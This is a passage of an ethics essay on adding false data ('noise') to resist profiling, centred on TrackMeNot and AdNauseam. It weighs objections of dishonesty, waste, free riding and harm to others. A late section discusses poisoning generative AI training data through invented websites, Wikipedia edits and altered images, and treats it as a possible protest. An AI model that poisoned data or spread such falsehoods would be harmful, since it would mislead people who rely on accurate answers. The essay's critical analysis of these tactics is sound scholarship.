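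### Weapons of the weak

Brunton and Nissenbaum call noise a "weapon of the weak", a phrase they take from the political scientist James C. Scott. He studied a Malaysian village to find out how people resist when they lack votes, money and force. The villagers could rarely risk confronting those who exploited them, so they worked slowly, feigned ignorance, pilfered and pretended to comply. Similarly, a TrackMeNot user appears to use the search engine normally while spoiling its record of her.

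Brunton and Nissenbaum acknowledge that browser users are not in the position of Scott's peasants. Zuckerman asks why a tenured professor at a prestigious university should feel powerless to change how technology is regulated. Selinger (2015), in *Internet Privacy*, points out that Nissenbaum's theory of privacy directly informs the work of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. She was therefore unusually well placed to influence the rules, even though she was weak as a Google user. The claim that no stronger remedy exists is more convincing for people who can neither influence regulation nor benefit from it, which is often true of the refugees, undocumented migrants and people under dictatorships that Agnew, McKee and colleagues (2023) mention in *Technologies of Resistance to AI*.

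Powerful people can use noise too. Neil Chilson (2018), in a critical review of Brunton and Nissenbaum's book, argues that the famous may need it more, since most people are already protected by being obscure. He also thinks noise is most disruptive when used by those with the most resources. The book itself describes how pro-government Twitter bots disrupted Russian protesters' discussions in 2011 by flooding them with messages. Brunton responds, in The Christian Science Monitor's *How to hide your digital trail in plain sight*, that a government with secret police, secure communications and money doesn't need noise to hide. This is a good reason to expect that the weak will use noise more often to protect themselves, but they aren't the only ones who can use it, so the justification has to come from the position of the person using it.

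Brunton and Nissenbaum use the philosopher John Rawls's principles to decide whose interests should give way. They first require that noise respect basic rights and liberties. They then apply his maximin principle, which favours the policy with the least bad worst outcome. They count people who are profiled without knowing how or why among the worse off, along with the poor and the sick. Letting these people add noise gives them some protection and costs advertisers a little money, so maximin favours allowing it over banning it.

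The result depends on which policies are compared and on who bears the loss. A good privacy law might protect the worst off better than either permitting or banning false data. A shopkeeper who pays for fake clicks may be poorer than the person whose browser sends them. Chilson adds that Rawls's theory can justify many systems of property rights, so it does little to settle who is entitled to the value of a profile.

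### Dishonesty

After a lecture on TrackMeNot, a woman in the audience said that its approval of deceit deeply troubled her. Brunton and Nissenbaum accept that adding noise can almost always be criticized as dishonest. They reply that most people would excuse a lie told under duress or to prevent serious harm. They think noise needs a legitimate purpose to be justified, but that such a purpose isn't enough on its own.

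Calling a decoy search a lie may concede too much. A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, and a search isn't a statement. Someone who types "Savannah kennels" is asking for web pages, not asserting that she owns a dog. The decoy is still deceptive, because she wants the search engine to draw a false conclusion.

Immanuel Kant held that one must not lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is, but he seems to have tolerated deception that involves no false statement. In his lectures on ethics, he said that a man may pack his luggage to make others think he is going on a journey, because they have no right to know his plans. A decoy search resembles packing the luggage, but a false date of birth on a form is a statement, because it answers a question. Invented events on a Facebook page are also statements, and the user's friends may believe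 them.

Whether adding false data is dishonest depends mainly on whether the people who rely on the data have a claim to the truth. It matters less that the recipient is a machine, since a decoy search that nobody at Google ever reads could still lead an advertiser to spend money. A patient should answer her doctor honestly because the doctor needs the facts to treat her. A search user has made no comparable commitment to be truthful. People search out of idle curiosity or on behalf of someone else, and no search company expects every query to reveal a real interest. The charge of dishonesty therefore seems weak against decoy searches and page visits, but strong against false answers to fair questions.

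### Waste

Critics complain that TrackMeNot wastes electricity, bandwidth and the capacity of search engines' servers. Brunton and Nissenbaum reply that nobody can call a use wasteful without some standard of proper use. People in Los Angeles and Seattle, for example, disagree about whether it is wasteful to water a lawn in a desert every day. Brunton and Nissenbaum suspect that critics of decoy searches are putting Google's preferences above its users' privacy, since nobody objects when a person searches for "ninja turtle". But they accept that noise that overwhelms a company's servers would need a very strong justification, such as clear evidence that the company was oppressing people.

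Chilson objects that, by long-standing custom and law, the owner of a resource is the main judge of whether somebody is wasting it. He writes that if noise is justified only once US property rights have been rewritten, its defenders have "a long road ahead". He is right about the usual rule, but Google invites the public to search for whatever they like without paying. The dispute is therefore about what users owe in return, which is a question of free riding rather than waste.

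Part of the objection about wasted resources applies no matter who owns the servers. If a search engine can identify and discard the decoys, sending them uses electricity without protecting anyone. Howe and Nissenbaum find complaints about bandwidth ironic, given how much of it advertisers and trackers use. That is a fair reply to an advertiser, but an ordinary ad blocker saves the same bandwidth without sending any clicks.

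### Free riding

The charge of free riding is that users who add false data exploit either other users, who keep supplying honest data, or the company, whose service they use without giving it a true profile.

Brunton and Nissenbaum see nothing wrong with using a tool that adds false data if the tool is freely available and its use leaves everyone else no worse off. They compare the user to an animal that outruns a predator, since the predator is to blame for what happens to the slower animals. Selinger explains that they want programmers to build free, simple tools partly so that protection isn't limited to a technical elite.

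TrackMeNot and AdNauseam are free, but using them may leave other people worse off. If companies respond to noise by checking every visitor for automated activity, people who have never installed a tool lose privacy too. Even a free tool can't protect everyone if it works only while few people use it. Search engines may be leaving decoy searches in users' profiles because so few people send them. In that case, today's users depend on everyone else searching honestly, and would lose their protection if everyone joined them. A group that tries to mislead a shared model doesn't have this problem, because it becomes more effective as it grows.

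Chilson thinks the more important question is what would happen if everybody did the same. If too many people use a service without helping to fund it, it may shrink or close, which leaves all of them worse off. The result would not be that bad for decoy searches, because a search engine that could no longer profile anyone could still match advertisements to the words in each search. It might earn less, or start charging, but some people would prefer that to being profiled. Fake clicks are harder to defend, because if everyone clicked on every advertisement, advertisers would stop paying by the click, even on websites that track nobody. AdNauseam reduces this problem by leaving alone the sites that promise not to track.

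Howe and Nissenbaum also argue that web content was never free, because taxpayers funded much of the internet's development. This is a weak reply, since those taxes don't pay the journalists whose pages carry the advertisements. They argue more convincingly that the charge depends on trackers having been entitled to the data in the first place. People who never had a say in the terms may reasonably dispute them.

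Small publishers have had little say either. Zuckerman considered what would happen if Global Voices, the nonprofit he co-founded, relied on advertising. Readers who used AdNauseam would look like the bots that commit click fraud, so the advertising network would not pay for them, and advertisers might leave the site. When he put this to Nissenbaum, hoping for a nuanced answer, she quipped, "Serves you right for working with those tracking-centric companies." Brunton and Nissenbaum excuse users who accept bad terms because refusing would mean giving up too much, and a small publisher with no other way to sell advertisements could make the same excuse.

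### Pollution

Critics who call noise "pollution" compare a database to a river. Brunton and Nissenbaum point out that most people already value clean rivers, while a database's owner has to show that the database deserves protection. They argue that spoiling data is wrong only if its accuracy is "ethically required". Noise is easiest to justify if it affects only the user's own record, harder if it distorts other people's records, and hardest if it stops the whole system from working.

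By this standard, advertising profiles deserve little protection, because accurate ones mainly benefit the companies that hold and use them. A public health database deserves much more, and anyone who spoils it has to explain why. Brunton and Nissenbaum still ask whether the people who supply the data carry a fair share of the burden. Someone with a rare disease might run a high risk of exposure for a study that mostly helps others. She should at least know how researchers will use and protect her data.

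These are good reasons to let her refuse to take part, but weaker ones to let her give false answers. Researchers can see that a record is missing and allow for it, whereas a false record can mislead them without their knowing. False data may also harm the people who give it. Chilson warns that if an entire ethnic group falsified its census forms, it could lose the benefits of policies based on the census.

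The standard is hard to apply when the same data has several uses. A decoy search about an illness misleads researchers who track the illness as well as advertisers. Leaving diseases out of the decoys would protect the researchers, but then the search company would know that every search about a disease was real, and those are among the searches that people most want to hide.

### False security

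Houssiau and colleagues object on behalf of users, arguing that protest doesn't excuse a weak tool if its developers also promise protection. They cite TrackMeNot and another tool whose designers called it "a proper option" for people concerned about their privacy.

Brunton and Nissenbaum compare privacy tools to safes, which manufacturers rate by how many hours a burglar would need to open them. A one-hour safe is good enough where the police arrive within 20 minutes. Likewise, noise only has to be strong enough for its purpose.

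Existing noise tools compare poorly with safes because they have no ratings for buyers to look up. Their users also rarely know how hard a profiler will try to defeat them. Richards and Hartzog (2017), in *Privacy's Trust Gap*, warn that people who misunderstand how a tool works may expose themselves to anything from embarrassment to criminal penalties.

Developers could meet this objection by promising less protection. TrackMeNot's developers, for example, could state on its website that a search engine might well identify half of a user's real searches if it tried. People who wanted to protest could still install the extension, and people with something dangerous to hide would know that they needed stronger protection.

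### Making the profiler responsible

The law professors Richards and Hartzog think self-defence leaves the duty to protect privacy with the wrong party. Under most American privacy law, a company publishes a policy, and people who dislike it have to stay away. A person who adds noise runs software instead of reading policies, but she still has to protect herself and suffers if she fails. The company can avoid responsibility for how it treats her. Richards and Hartzog call the result "second-best" privacy.

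They would prefer companies and governments that hold personal data to have four duties. These organisations should be honest, making sure people understand what happens to their data. They should be discreet, treating the data as confidential unless people would expect otherwise. They should protect it from outsiders. Above all, they should be loyal, putting people's interests ahead of their own short-term gain. A loyal search company would not tell a lender that someone had looked for debt advice, so that person would not need to hide the search.

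Richards and Hartzog also worry that noise spreads distrust in relationships people can't do without. If patients regularly misled their doctors and borrowers misled their banks, health care and credit would get worse. They accept that noise is most useful where there is no such relationship, as with data brokers and intelligence agencies.

They answer the claim that the law is too slow by listing recent successes. The US Supreme Court had ruled that the police need a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest. California had passed a law requiring the police to get a warrant before reading emails or documents stored online. The FTC had reached agreements with many of the largest internet companies, typically requiring them to set up privacy and security programmes. This is progress, but the first two examples restrain the police, not companies. The EU's GDPR, which came too late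 for their list, puts more of the duty on companies.

People can support better laws and use noise in the meantime. Noise would hinder those laws if it persuaded people that they no longer needed them, or made companies less willing to accept duties towards users. Richards and Hartzog fear something like this but offer no evidence that it has happened. Their argument is stronger where a company already meets the four duties, because a user who deceives it can't claim that she had no better protection.

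The science fiction writer David Brin rejects hiding altogether. In an essay published by IEET, a technology ethics institute, he calls it cowardly and asks for one case in which it restrained people who sought power over others. The secret ballot seems to be one, since it left landlords and employers much less able to punish people for their votes. But governments introduced it by law, so this example also supports Richards and Hartzog's preference for rules over self-defence.

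### Shielding fraud and abuse

Noise can also protect people who deserve to be caught. Zuckerman recounts Nissenbaum's example of a man who robbed a bank in Washington State in 2008. He had advertised for road workers and told applicants to come in the same clothes he would be wearing. A dozen turned up, and he escaped among them. Brunton and Nissenbaum readily condemn him, because his purpose was illegitimate and he violated other people's rights.

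A developer, however, can't check every user's purpose. Agnew and colleagues, who were all at Google DeepMind, argue that a tool for resisting AI should need consent only from the people being harmed, because a company or government that benefits from the harm would refuse. They also acknowledge that it is hard to tell genuine resistance from misuse. Their requirement makes this problem harder to solve, because a tool that harmed people can use without anyone else's permission is also open to fraudsters.

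Developers can still consider how much a tool would help each kind of user. Decoy searches offer little to a fraudster, because his victims and bank records provide better evidence than his search history. A border that hides a number plate from cameras protects drivers who object to being tracked, but it also protects hit-and-run drivers. Cloaking photographs could stop a stalker from identifying a woman with a face search engine, but it could also stop her from finding out that a man on a dating site has used the same pictures under several names. Number-plate borders and photo cloaking need a stronger justification than decoy searches because they can defeat checks that most people would want to keep.

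### Civil disobedience

In a post reprinted by PogoWasRight, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes an account by Nissenbaum and others that includes civil disobedience among the uses of noise. Rawls defines civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change a law or policy. Those who take part accept the legal penalty, which helps show that they are sincere and respect the law in general. Rosa Parks, for example, openly refused to give up her seat on a bus in Alabama, and the police arrested her.

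Most noise, by contrast, is covert, because a decoy protects its user only if the profiler mistakes it for real activity. The user usually faces no penalty and probably breaks no law. She also gains some privacy, so an onlooker has less reason to think that she is acting on principle. Rawls's term for covert refusal, "conscientious evasion", fits noise better. Evasion can be justified too, as when someone hides a fugitive slave. But secret noise can't persuade the public, so its justification has to rest on the protection it gives.

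AdNauseam has a slider that sets how many advertisements the extension clicks on, so users can choose between avoiding detection and making a protest. Howe and Nissenbaum assume that the extension will be harder to detect if it clicks on only a few advertisements, and that the protest will be clearer if it clicks on all of them.

Some noise can be both open and effective. A TrackMeNot user can tell everyone that she runs the extension, as long as she doesn't say which searches are fake. Richards and Hartzog mention an organised effort by non-Muslims to sign up if the US government created the registry of Muslims that Donald Trump had considered as a candidate. Signing up would have been a public act of solidarity. It would also have made the registry less useful, because officials who knew that many entries were false would still not have known which ones.

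### Poisoning AI models

Recent writing on the ethics of noise also considers false data in the training data of generative AI models. In an article that Stuff republished in 2026, three academics at Monash University compare data poisoning to older forms of sabotage, such as hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls. They argue that poisoning may be ethical civil disobedience if AI companies, with the state's approval, threaten people's rights to privacy, copyright or safe and secure work. They cite Rawls's view that civil disobedience can help stabilise a constitutional system. But Rawls defines civil disobedience as a public act, so secret poisoning doesn't qualify.

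They also see a serious problem in people trusting AI systems too much. Poisoning that makes a model less accurate can harm the people who rely on its answers. For example, a chatbot's false answer about a medicine could hurt someone who has no part in a dispute over copyright.

The danger depends on what people falsify. An artist who alters her own pictures to stop an image generator from copying her style puts few other people at risk. Even the Australian Federal Police have supported this kind of noise, according to the article in Stuff, by creating Silverer with Monash University. Silverer lets people alter their photographs so that others can't use them in deepfakes. The article also lists invented websites and edits to Wikipedia as ways to poison a model. These are much harder to justify, because they mislead human readers immediately and are unlikely to achieve a distant aim such as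 preventing mass unemployment.

In the abstract of her 2025 talk on the ethics of noise, Nissenbaum describes the threats to privacy as far more intense than when she began, which would strengthen the case for resistance. She also says she will explain why she and her colleagues chose the designs of TrackMeNot and AdNauseam over others that were possibly more effective. That choice is moral as well as technical by the standard she set with Brunton, because a tool that burdens others should work at least as well as the less harmful alternatives.

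### Four cases

Whether adding false data is justified depends on consent to the profiling, the alternatives, the stakes and who else the false data could harm. These conditions vary widely between profilers.

| Profiler | Consent | Alternatives to noise | What is at stake | Who else noise could harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease survey | Yes, if people can refuse | Not taking part | Exposure of an illness | Patients who need accurate research |
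| Employer | Partly, through the job contract | A complaint, a union or another job | Pay, employment and privacy at home | Colleagues and customers |
| Police camera | None from the individual, though voters may have approved it | Courts and elections, both slow | Being identified, stopped or arrested | Strangers it misidentifies and victims of crime |
| Advertising network | Only to terms that people can't change | A blocker | Usually which advertisements people see | Small advertisers and publishers |

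When people give false answers to a disease survey, their ability to refuse matters more morally than the value of the research. False answers are hard to defend if the survey is voluntary, because anyone who distrusts the researchers can decline to take part. They seem much easier to justify if the survey is compulsory and the government passes the answers to immigration officers. The harm to research is the same, but people can no longer refuse, and an honest answer could lead to deportation.

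Consent also matters at work, but it doesn't settle every case. An employee who jams a key on her keyboard to be paid for hours she didn't work deceives her employer about what it is paying for. One who does the same while reading a paper file misleads her employer about her typing but not about whether she is working, and the employer has a much weaker claim to know about the typing. Agreeing to do a job doesn't mean agreeing to every kind of monitoring, especially for someone who can't afford to leave.

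The stakes are high with police cameras, and people have no practical way to refuse them. Chilson believes that noise is most justified against unwarranted government surveillance and much less so against companies. "Targeted advertising is not targeted killing," he writes. But governments also watch people for purposes that most of the public supports. Brunton and Nissenbaum themselves suggest that people might be less tolerant of noise aimed at airport security. A peaceful protester who wants to avoid a permanent record of her face has a good case, provided that her clothing doesn't cause the camera system to identify her as someone else.

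The stakes are usually lower when false data is aimed at an advertising network, and the alternatives are better. Howe and Nissenbaum suggest that noise may be even more legitimate here than in search, because people can switch to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that doesn't track them, but can't avoid tracking by advertisers without giving up the web. But blockers already stop much of that tracking, which weakens the argument. Howe and Nissenbaum reply that a blocker protects only the person who installs it. They follow the political scientist Priscilla Regan in treating privacy as a collective good, like clean air. A benefit to everyone could justify some cost to advertisers and publishers, but only if fake clicks reduce the profiling of other people, which nobody has shown. Someone who only wants to avoid being tracked can use a blocker and spare small shops the cost of fake clicks.
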